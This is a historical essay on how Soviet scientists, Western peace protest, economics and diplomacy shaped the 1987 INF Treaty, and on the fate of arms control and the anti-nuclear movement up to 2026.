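Evangelista argues that the Soviet system's centralisation helped the scientists once they had access to it. A few people made security policy in secret, so an outsider without a well-placed Soviet friend had almost no chance of influencing it. But if the top leader liked an idea, he could impose it on the generals without winning a vote. Outsiders had many more ways to reach American policymakers, but many more people in the American government could block a proposal.

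For the seismic project, Velikhov needed six days to get approval for foreigners to work in a closed military region. In the United States, middle-ranking officials following standard procedures granted the export licence, but the administration obstructed the Soviet seismologists' visas. It insisted that they first visit the Nevada test site to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The seismologists refused, so they could stay only seven days and had to choose the Nevada station sites from California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

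Evangelista found support for his argument in what happened after 1989, when the Soviet system opened up. Disarmament campaigners could then speak much more freely in Moscow but achieved less. Parliament, the press and the arms industry all influenced policy, and supporters of nuclear tests and missile defences could find foreign allies too.

Such easy access also had a disadvantage. In 1987 another Soviet scientist told Velikhov that instruments could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away, and Velikhov told Gorbachev before anyone had done the calculations. Gorbachev announced the supposed breakthrough to the world. Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Soviet space research institute, recalls in Peace Magazine that several scientists signed a letter to Gorbachev explaining why the method could not work, but officials kept it from him. When Americans and Soviets tested detectors on a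 Soviet cruiser in 1989, the method failed. The best result came from a helicopter that picked up the warhead's neutrons from 70 metres.

### Did Gorbachev already want these ideas?

Many historians would give the scientists less credit. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of complex accounts of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but very few of how economic pressures did. Gorbachev inherited a stagnant economy and a huge military budget, so he had reason to seek arms control regardless of what the scientists told him. The moratorium was also good publicity. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's extension of it in August seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in the West.

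Economic trouble explains why Gorbachev wanted an agreement better than it explains how he pursued it. He could have saved money by bargaining for equal cuts, as his generals would have preferred. His decisions to stop nuclear tests unilaterally and let Americans into Kazakhstan were unusual, and scientists had proposed both. The Soviet military disliked these decisions, so it is less likely that he would have made them without advisers such as Velikhov.

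The scientists still needed a leader who wanted their help. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret site where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused within five days, after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov got Americans in two years later, and they found only weak lasers.

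Much the same advisers achieved far more under Gorbachev than they had before him. Brezhnev knew Arbatov and was Chazov's patient, and American scientists were already holding regular talks with their Soviet colleagues in his last years. Physics Today says these talks helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, under Yuri Andropov. But no Soviet leader in those years stopped nuclear tests or let foreigners monitor a test site.

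## Did protest help to bring about the INF Treaty?

President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Protest contributed most at the start, by pushing the United States into talks in 1981 and by giving NATO a reason to propose scrapping the missiles altogether. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal for almost five years before Gorbachev accepted it, for reasons that had little to do with Western protest. Governments that had made the offer largely to calm their own voters could not then withdraw it.

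### Getting to the table

NATO had promised talks in 1979, but the new Reagan administration was in no hurry to hold them. According to The Nation's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a meeting of Catholic bishops that the United States would not negotiate seriously until it had rearmed, which he thought would take eight years. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes the quarrel inside the administration in early 1981. Weinberger was fed up with European "moaning and groaning", and the national security adviser, Richard Allen, did not want to give in to "blackmail", but Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted to start soon because the allies needed talks.

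Oliver Barton, in his chapter in Gassert and colleagues, uses British Foreign Office files to show how the allies made their case. Margaret Thatcher and her foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, explained the realities of European politics to Weinberger in February. At a National Security Council meeting on 30 April, Haig cited them both in arguing that European leaders could not keep domestic support for the missiles without a date for talks. Reagan let him announce that talks would begin by the end of the year. In May Chancellor Schmidt of West Germany threatened to resign if his party turned against the missiles. The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November.

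Thatcher wanted the missiles and had no sympathy with the protesters, so her testimony about their influence is valuable. But Reagan decided in the spring to negotiate, months before the first huge marches that October, so the marches cannot have caused his decision. The pressure came mostly from rebellious members of governing parties, above all Schmidt's Social Democrats. NATO had also promised the talks before the movement grew large, so they would probably have happened without it, though later.

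Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had campaigned for the freeze as a student, tested whether protest generally has this effect. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) examined when the United States was willing to enter talks on long-range nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He used case studies and a multivariate analysis, which estimates how closely one factor is associated with an outcome while holding the other measured factors constant. He found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks.

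The test did not cover the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and the Cold War offers a limited number of decisions to analyse. The result could also reflect an unmeasured shared cause, such as an international crisis. Still, it fits what the British files show about 1981. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looked back on his research and concluded that protest can put arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal, on the agenda, but has little influence on the details once serious bargaining starts. Campaigners can become useful again when a treaty needs the Senate's approval.

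### The zero option and the banners

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a leader of the END campaign. "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners," he told her with a chuckle, meaning the ones that read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

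Burt's remark has been embellished in later accounts. The Week's *The women of Greenham Common and their legacy 40 years on* reports that one of Reagan's advisers said the idea came "straight off the women's banners". But Burt was talking to a member of END about a slogan that protesters used all over Europe, and the Greenham camp was then less than three months old. He was also a poor source on the idea's origin. He worked for Haig, who had argued against the version that Reagan announced, and the remark sounds like a joke at the expense of the Pentagon officials who had won the argument.

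Eliminating the missiles was already a possibility in December 1979. Barton describes a confidential NATO document from that month that called complete elimination "highly unlikely", and the Dutch had wanted to say publicly that an agreement could cancel all the new missiles. Schmidt's government took up the idea in 1981. Tim Geiger, in another chapter of Gassert and colleagues, explains that Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, hoped it would weaken the protests. They lobbied for it in Washington and the other allied capitals, and pressed it on Brezhnev when he visited Bonn.

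In the Pentagon, the idea appealed to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control. Time called it "originally a European idea" that Perle extended to the SS-20s in Asia, on the grounds that the mobile missiles could be moved west. Perle recalled that his boss, Weinberger, was reluctant at first because he "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", which would have kept the American missiles out of Europe. By 13 October Weinberger was recommending the plan to the National Security Council as a way to "capture world opinion". He said that if the Soviets refused, the Europeans would have no real alternative to taking the American missiles.

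Several officials later admitted that they had expected a refusal. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called the proposal "a formula for stalemate". In the discussion summarised by the Wilson Center, Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, called it a ploy to win public support for the missiles. Reagan wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and mentioned the thousands protesting in the streets. He seems to have been more sincere about the offer than the Pentagon was, since he wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons.

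Haig and the allies had preferred a looser offer that the British called "zero plus". Elimination would be the ultimate aim, but NATO would accept equal numbers above zero. British diplomats thought they had prevailed until the day of Reagan's speech, when they learned that he would accept only elimination. Many West German peace activists also disliked Reagan's offer, because they were sure that Moscow would reject it and the talks would fail.

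So the protests were the main reason for making the Pentagon's proposal, although the Pentagon did not take the idea from the protesters' banners. Most of the officials involved wanted the missiles in Europe. Michael Quinlan, the leading thinker on deterrence at the British defence ministry, believed that NATO needed them even if the Soviets had no SS-20s, because the alliance had too few options between short-range nuclear weapons and all-out war. Without the protests, NATO would probably have opened with the aim it had announced in 1979, equal limits for both sides, and a successful negotiation would have left both sides with some missiles.

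### Concessions and a walkout

Peter Swiers, a State Department official at the time, recalled the delegation's first instructions in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats. The Americans were to present the zero option and, if the Soviets turned it down, say "Thank you", go home and start installing the missiles. Somebody then added a phrase telling them to listen to the Soviet reply. Swiers thought the addition was very important because it kept the negotiations going.

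The chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, went much further in the summer of 1982. He and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sat on a log in the woods above Geneva and sketched a compromise without authority from either capital. The United States would give up the Pershing II, the weapon the Soviets feared most, and the two sides would keep equal numbers of missiles, cruise missiles for the Americans and SS-20s for the Soviets. British and French weapons would not count. Reagan was open to the plan at first, but Perle, who had been away, came back and got Weinberger to oppose it. Perle complained that Nitze was "an inveterate problem solver". Moscow did not take up the plan either.

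European governments kept asking for something more flexible. Kenneth Adelman, who became director of the arms control agency in 1983, remembered them as "nervous about their public, scared to death". In December 1982 George Shultz, Haig's successor, warned Reagan that the allies "could not withstand the heat of political pressure" unless the United States was making reasonable proposals. Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, Schmidt's successor, also lobbied for a change. In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim agreement with equal numbers above zero, and he made further offers in September and November.

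This is the clearest case of protest changing the American position during the negotiations, but it moved that position away from what the protesters wanted. If Moscow had accepted an interim offer or the bargain in the woods, some cruise missiles would have stayed in Europe, very likely including some at Greenham Common.

Protest seems to have made the Soviet Union less willing to compromise. Geiger writes that Moscow hoped the peace movements would stop the deployment of the American missiles, which would let it keep its own without making concessions. British diplomats concluded in 1982 that the Soviets would not bargain seriously until they were sure that deployment would go ahead. The Soviets walked out of the talks in November 1983, after the West German parliament approved the missiles.

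The movement probably deserves only a small share of the blame for this deadlock. The Soviet leaders were old and ill, and their arms industry had great power over policy. Vitaly Kataev, who worked on the defence industry as a member of the Central Committee's staff, said that a few senior defence officials had decided, without expert advice, to deploy the SS-20. The same people seem unlikely to have scrapped it in 1982, even if there had been no protests in the West.

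### Why Reagan changed his tone

On 16 January 1984, less than two months after the walkout, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech in which he said, "I support a zero option for all nuclear arms." In a Boston Review article that draws on his interviews with Reagan's officials, Wittner connects the speech to the anti-missile demonstrations of the previous autumn. Shultz and Reagan were rattled, and Shultz wrote that "we could not leave matters as they stood."

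In October 1983, the month of the largest European marches, Reagan made a remark to Shultz that campaigners like to quote. According to Shultz's memoir, *Turmoil and Triumph*, Reagan said that if things got hotter and "arms control remains an issue", he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark ties abolition to political pressure, but Reagan was thinking aloud and never put the proposal to Andropov. It does not show that the protests led him to propose abolition in 1983.

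Reagan had also wanted abolition before the pressure became so strong. In her chapter in Gassert and colleagues' book, Beth Fischer says that he drafted a letter to Brezhnev in 1981 about a world without nuclear weapons. Haig thought it naive and talked him out of sending it. Fischer had earlier argued that Reagan reversed his policy around the start of 1984. She now thinks that he was fairly consistent, and that he saw his military build-up as a way to force the Soviets to accept cuts. His advisers did not share his wish for abolition. In late 1983 Shultz gave him a paper defending mutual deterrence and admitted that it made little impression.

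The coming election was another reason for Reagan to speak more gently. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that the public's fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" for the president. In the summer of 1984 he and his colleagues thought that Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, was close enough to overtake Reagan. That September Reagan welcomed the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to the White House in front of photographers from around the world.

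But the speech of January 1984 was meant for Moscow as well as for American voters. Its writer, Jack Matlock, had joined the National Security Council staff some months earlier, after hearing that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets". Protest and the election probably led Reagan to say earlier and more often what he already believed, and made it harder for his advisers to stop him.

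### Reykjavik

Gorbachev took power in March 1985, as the two governments were returning to Geneva. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, beginning with the intermediate-range missiles in Europe and half of each superpower's long-range weapons. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, writing in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, trace the plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, who had a small group working on it in secret.

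The Soviet generals had a military reason to want nuclear weapons out of Europe. Soviet war planners assumed their armies would advance 150 km a day. In studies in 1968 and 1972, the General Staff found that after nuclear strikes the armies could not advance even 50 km a day, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Without nuclear weapons, the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces would count for more. One Soviet arms control expert wrote that Akhromeyev had this advantage in mind in case the Americans said yes, though few on the Soviet side expected them to.

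Many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Shultz told his arms control staff that abolition was "a political hot button". When Gorbachev suggested a meeting in Iceland that autumn, some of Reagan's advisers opposed it, but his chief of staff, Donald Regan, thought that delay "could have incalculable consequences in terms of world opinion". Concern about public opinion clearly helped get Reagan to Reykjavik, although he was eager to negotiate anyway.

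At the summit, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev conceded two points that had blocked agreement for years. He stopped insisting that British and French weapons be counted, and he accepted deep cuts in the missiles in Asia as well as the removal of those in Europe. But he tied these concessions to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme, the "Star Wars" project of 1983. Reagan refused the limits, and the summit ended without an agreement.

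The Week reports that Gorbachev later "specifically said" that the Greenham women had influenced his decision to go to Reykjavik, but gives no quotation, date or place. He may well have complimented the women, as he did the doctors of IPPNW. However, the Soviet records that Savranskaya and Blanton discuss suggest other motives, including his belief, formed when he met Reagan in Geneva the year before, that Reagan really did want abolition. In preparations a week before the summit, Gorbachev described the Pershing II, which was not based at Greenham, as "a gun pressed to our temple".

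Reykjavik also changed how Thatcher saw the zero option. Reagan had talked there about eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, which would have threatened Britain's nuclear force. Barton describes how she went to Reagan afterwards and urged him to concentrate on the missiles in Europe instead. She still disliked giving those up, but thought it much better than eliminating all ballistic missiles.

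### Gorbachev unties the package

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on the missiles in Europe without waiting for a deal on missile defence. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged this three days earlier in a memorandum about American politics. Yakovlev argued that the Republican right was strong and a presidential election was approaching, so Gorbachev needed a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles soon if he also wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was in office. Soviet scientists had also helped to convince Gorbachev that the American missile defence system was unlikely to work in the foreseeable future.

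The best evidence that protest influenced Moscow comes from notes that Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev took of the Politburo's discussion that month. Gorbachev told his colleagues that untying the package "will be our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He said this in private and at the time, which makes it stronger evidence than any later praise he gave campaigners.

It doesn't show that the marchers persuaded Gorbachev, though. Soviet leaders had always paid attention to Western opinion because they could use it against Western governments. Boston Review goes too far in saying that he acted on "the advice of antinuclear activists". The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov did argue for a separate agreement at a forum in Moscow early that year, and one American historian gives him much of the credit. But Savranskaya and Blanton conclude from Gorbachev's internal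 papers that other people mattered more. Gorbachev had already been telling the Politburo to "stop being afraid" of the American programme since March 1986.

Public opinion mattered more to what happened next in the West. The zero option had been the Reagan administration's public position throughout the fight over deployment, and Shultz wrote that reversing it now "would be political dynamite". The British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his West German colleague that he had reservations about the zero option but that NATO could not reject it. In the spring of 1987 Gorbachev offered to scrap missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km as well, a proposal known as the "double zero". Thatcher disliked this too, but she came out in favour in May, when Washington already supported it and a British election was due in June.

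In West Germany the double zero nearly broke up the government. Kohl's conservative allies wanted to keep 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which belonged to the West German forces but carried American warheads. Philipp Gassert argues that Kohl gave them up because he knew what the public thought and could not risk another autumn like that of 1983. The organised movement had largely fallen apart by then, but years of argument had led the public to expect disarmament, and Kohl had to respond to that expectation whether or not anyone was marching.

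Reagan had a more personal reason to want a treaty. He badly needed a success because he had been caught up since November 1986 in the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that paid for a rebel war in Nicaragua.

### What the treaty said

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, with their launchers, within three years of its entry into force on 1 June 1988. It applied anywhere in the world. These are the numbers they destroyed:

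| Type of missile | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 809 (654 SS-20s, 149 SS-4s, 6 SS-5s) | 234 Pershing IIs |
| Ground-launched cruise | 80 | 443 |
| Shorter-range ballistic | 957 (718 SS-12s, 239 SS-23s) | 169 Pershing IAs |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The missiles eliminated under the treaty made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the superpowers' nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and it let each side keep the warheads from the missiles it scrapped. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that the Americans were about to turn Pershing II warheads into bombs for aircraft.

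There is little sign that protest influenced the negotiations over inspection, which produced stricter rules than any earlier arms control treaty. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile factory in each country. In March 1987 the Soviets offered inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the United States was willing to accept on its own territory. Western campaigners had asked for the missiles to be removed, but few had strong views on how to verify their removal.

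Protest had just as little to do with the most disputed Soviet concession. The SS-23 was a new missile with a tested range of 400 km, so the treaty should not have covered it. Shultz told Gorbachev in April 1987 that if the Soviet Union kept it, the United States would have to deploy something similar. Gorbachev gave it up in a meeting to which he had not invited Akhromeyev, who would have objected. The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". He lost his job at the end of May, after a young West German flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square.

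These details support Knopf's finding that protest rarely shapes a treaty's terms. The important exception is the treaty's main term, a limit of zero intermediate-range missiles, which NATO had adopted in 1981 with the protesters in mind.

### Strength, economics and new thinking

"We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," George Bush said in 1992. "We said 'peace through strength', and it worked." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* similarly presents the zero option as Reagan's "better way" and mocks the experts who thought it unrealistic. ADST's introduction to its interviews attributes the treaty to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise, and Moscow's realisation that it would rather lose its own missiles than live with the Pershing II.

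No Soviet leader before Gorbachev had offered anything close to zero, and Gorbachev wrote that with the treaty "we had literally removed a pistol held to our head". If the marchers had kept the American missiles out of Western Europe in 1983, he would have had much less reason to scrap 654 SS-20s. He might have withdrawn some of them to improve relations, since he was willing to stop nuclear tests unilaterally, but his generals were unlikely to have let him give them all up without getting something in return.

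NATO's firmness explains less about the timing. When NATO deployed its missiles, the Soviets immediately walked out of the talks and then placed new missiles in Eastern Europe. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by making Moscow less willing to compromise. The Soviet position changed only after a new leader took over. Firmness also cannot explain why NATO offered to give up its missiles, because some of the firmest people in the alliance wanted to keep them whatever the Soviets did. The British defence ministry would never have proposed the zero option on its own.

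Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to end the arms race, but the INF Treaty covered only a small part of the arsenal, and the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it destroyed. Gorbachev probably valued the treaty less for its direct savings than for the better relations and larger cuts he hoped would follow.

The German political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen combined several of these causes in his 1991 article *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?* He traced the zero option to West German domestic politics, and Gorbachev's acceptance of it to "new thinking" about security, which had borrowed some of its ideas from Western European Social Democrats and peace researchers. In this account, protest influenced both sides indirectly, through parties and experts. He rejected the idea that NATO's missiles had simply forced the Soviets to give in. His argument explains both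 the zero option and its acceptance better than any single cause does, but it probably gives too little weight to the Pershing II, which Gorbachev kept mentioning in private.

### How much credit?

Wittner makes the largest claim for the movement, concluding that nuclear arms control and disarmament measures "have resulted primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign". His interviews are valuable because in them Reagan's officials explain their decisions by reference to protest, even officials who despised it, such as Perle and Weinberger. The interviews are strongest on 1981 to 1984 and much weaker on Moscow in 1986 and 1987, where a handful of people made the decisions that produced the treaty and had their own military and diplomatic reasons for them.

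Riveles, who dealt with the movement as an official, accepted that it had influence but did not recognise the "beleaguered, apprehensive officials" in Wittner's book. He remembered both sides competing for public opinion, with the government often winning. His example is the zero option, which worked as intended for several years. Governments used it to justify the missiles, which were then deployed.

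Ford thinks Wittner and Knopf both overstate their case. He argues that American arms control has succeeded when leaders resisted the protesters and put security first, and that the easing of the Cold War made reductions possible rather than the other way round. The first point fits the 1983 deployment but leaves out the reason for the 1981 offer. As for the second, the treaty came two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and the trust Reagan and Gorbachev built while negotiating it helped to ease the Cold War.

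Ford's more general objection, that protest puts more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships, describes the early 1980s well. Washington kept softening its position while Moscow waited for the protesters to win. Yet the Soviet Union eventually destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, because Western governments had publicly committed themselves to a proposal that favoured their own side and Gorbachev agreed to it. This outcome depended on the protesters failing to stop NATO's missile deployment in 1983. If they had succeeded, NATO would have had almost nothing to trade for the SS-20s, and Ford's objection would be very hard to answer.

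## What became of the movement and its treaties after 1987?

The mass movement faded within a few years of the INF Treaty, as the Cold War ended. The world now has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as in the mid-1980s, mostly because governments got rid of weapons they no longer wanted. But the INF Treaty ended in 2019 and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, both without large street protests.

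### After the emergency

CND's national membership fell from a peak of about 110,000 in the 1980s to 32,000 by 2006. The movement shrank because people were less afraid, much as it had after 1963. The cruise missiles that had led so many members to join were being removed, and after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 few people expected a nuclear war in Europe. Labour, which had lost two elections while promising unilateral disarmament, dropped the policy, also in 1989. CND had not achieved its original aim, because Britain kept its nuclear weapons. In December 1994 the Royal Navy sent its first Trident submarine on patrol.

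Many campaigners stayed in politics. Rainer Eppelmann, the pastor who helped write the Berlin Appeal, became East Germany's last defence minister in 1990 and had "disarmament" added to the title. Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe, jailed after an END member visited them in 1983, helped found two of the opposition groups of 1989. In the West, the doctors of IPPNW continued their work, as did Pugwash, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat.

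The movement may also have left behind a public reluctance to see nuclear weapons used. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that protest helped make non-use a moral rule, which restrained American leaders even against enemies without nuclear weapons. But in a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, which asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran, about 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers from dying in an invasion. People may take a hypothetical question less seriously than a real attack, but the result suggests that many Americans would accept the use of nuclear weapons if it saved enough American soldiers.

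### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the total at 12,187 in January 2026, about 83 per cent below the peak.

Treaties directly account for less than a third of the fall of about 58,000 in the world's nuclear warheads. When the superpowers exchanged figures for START I in 1990, they counted about 21,000 long-range warheads between them. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, or 3,100 together. The treaties therefore covered a reduction of nearly 18,000, though this comparison is rough because they counted the weapons on bombers differently. Neither treaty required either side to destroy warheads, only to remove them from their missiles or aircraft.

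Much of the remaining fall in weapon numbers came from short-range weapons that no treaty limited. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all such weapons from its army and ships. He wanted the Soviet weapons under safe control before the country broke up. Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. By some estimates, the two announcements took about 17,000 weapons out of service without any inspections. Later, American power stations burned uranium from some 20,000 dismantled Russian warheads.

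The end of the Cold War explains these cuts much better than protest does, since hardly anyone was marching against nuclear weapons in 1991. The treaties still helped, because each government could retire weapons more confidently when inspectors reported what the other had.

The decline in the world's nuclear stockpile is now nearly over. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total number of warheads fell by 144 in a year, while the number available for use rose by 141 to 9,745. The total fell only because Russia and the United States were still dismantling retired warheads. About 2,440 of these remain, and SIPRI expects that new weapons will soon enter the stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled.

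### A treaty without the nuclear states

In 2007 IPPNW's Australian members launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Rebecca Johnson, who had lived at Greenham for five years, was a founding co-chair. In *Standing on the threshold*, Johnson (2012) argued for a worldwide ban in which countries without nuclear weapons would have at least as much say as those with them. She was encouraged by the INF Treaty, and recalled hearing Gorbachev tell a Pugwash meeting that he had dared to go to Reykjavik because he trusted the peace movement and the Greenham women to stop America from taking unfair advantage. Gorbachev's papers from 1986 record other reasons, but his remark shows why the campaigners thought they could influence arms control again.

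At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, ICAN and sympathetic governments asked what a single nuclear explosion would do to a city and whether anyone could help the survivors, and avoided arguments about the balance of power. They also moved the issue from the usual disarmament talks in Geneva, which work by consensus and can be blocked by any nuclear state, to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to negotiate a ban.

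The nuclear states and nearly all their allies stayed away from the negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. Its parliament had insisted on it after a petition organised partly by the successor to the Interchurch Peace Council. The Dutch then cast the only vote against the treaty, which passed by 122 to 1 on 7 July 2017. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor whom Johnson also counts as a Greenham woman, helped to accept it.

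The 2024 Nobel Peace Prize went to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. They had founded it in 1956, during the protests that followed the Bravo test. The committee credited the survivors' testimony with helping to create the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 2024 the survivors' average age was over 85.

The prohibition treaty came into force in January 2021. Its members may not make, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country keep them on their territory. They must also help people harmed by nuclear explosions. About half of the world's countries have signed or joined it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. Because the treaty binds only its members, it has not removed any warheads. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that the treaty "clearly disregards the realities of the international security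 environment".

Supporters answer that the treaty is meant to stigmatise the weapons first. Their model is the 1997 ban on landmines, which made many countries outside it more reluctant to use or sell them. The comparison weakened in 2025, when Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty out of fear of Russia. The prohibition treaty also has the problem Ford identified in the protests of the 1980s. A campaign might persuade the Dutch or the Germans to join and send American bombs home, but it has no comparable way to pressure Moscow.

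The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. IPPNW sent its co-president, the Finnish neurologist Kati Juva, to speak (IPPNW, 2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed on how to organise help for victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they left its long-term funding unsettled. This help may be the treaty's most useful result for some time, since it does not need the nuclear states' consent.

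### The old treaties end

| Treaty | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | In force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in August 2019 |
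| START I, 1991 | Long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear tests | Never came into force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty. Russia denied it and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. NATO's governments accepted the American account. Some of President Trump's advisers also disliked the treaty because it left China free to build the missiles it banned. In February 2019 Trump gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty required.

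New START was failing before it expired, because Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. President Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits while the two sides negotiated a new one. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (February 2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. By December there were still no negotiations.

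Trump wants a new agreement to include China. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits when Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000. Trump said that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he remarked, "You only need about ten," but called deep cuts "a hard thing to do".

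Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China and Russia had endorsed the same statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats, so repeating it commits them to little.

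### Lakenheath

Both sides have been preparing new or reopened sites in Europe for nuclear weapons. Putin announced in 2023 that Russia had begun moving short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, of a type the INF Treaty had banned, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It did not carry a nuclear warhead.

The United States has about 100 nuclear bombs at European bases, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), down from several thousand nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. It had removed its last nuclear weapons from Britain by 2008 but is now preparing to bring bombs back to RAF Lakenheath, an American fighter base in Suffolk. *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (McDowall and Kristensen, 2026) uses satellite images and planning documents to show that builders there are fencing off 22 aircraft shelters, each with an underground vault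 for bombs. Lakenheath could become the largest American nuclear storage site in Europe. Britain is also buying 12 American F-35A aircraft that can carry such bombs, to be based at RAF Marham in Norfolk.

Nobody outside the two governments knows for certain whether the bombs have arrived. Press reports say that two American transport aircraft delivered them in July 2025. McDowall and Kristensen doubt this, because the air force's budget documents said that Lakenheath did not yet have the security needed to store them, and the security work is not due to finish until October 2029. The reports could still be right if the air force accepted temporary protection.

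### Why did so few people protest?

People see little change when a treaty ends. No new missiles appeared when New START expired. In 1979, by contrast, NATO announced how many missiles it would deploy and when, and local people soon knew which bases would receive them.

Two later protests support this explanation, because both began with actual explosions. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test in Kazakhstan, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to call for protests. His movement collected more than a million signatures. The Soviet Union held its last test there that October, and Kazakhstan's leader closed the site in 1991. When France resumed testing in the South Pacific in 1995, people in many countries boycotted French wine. France stopped testing permanently after six of the eight tests it had planned.

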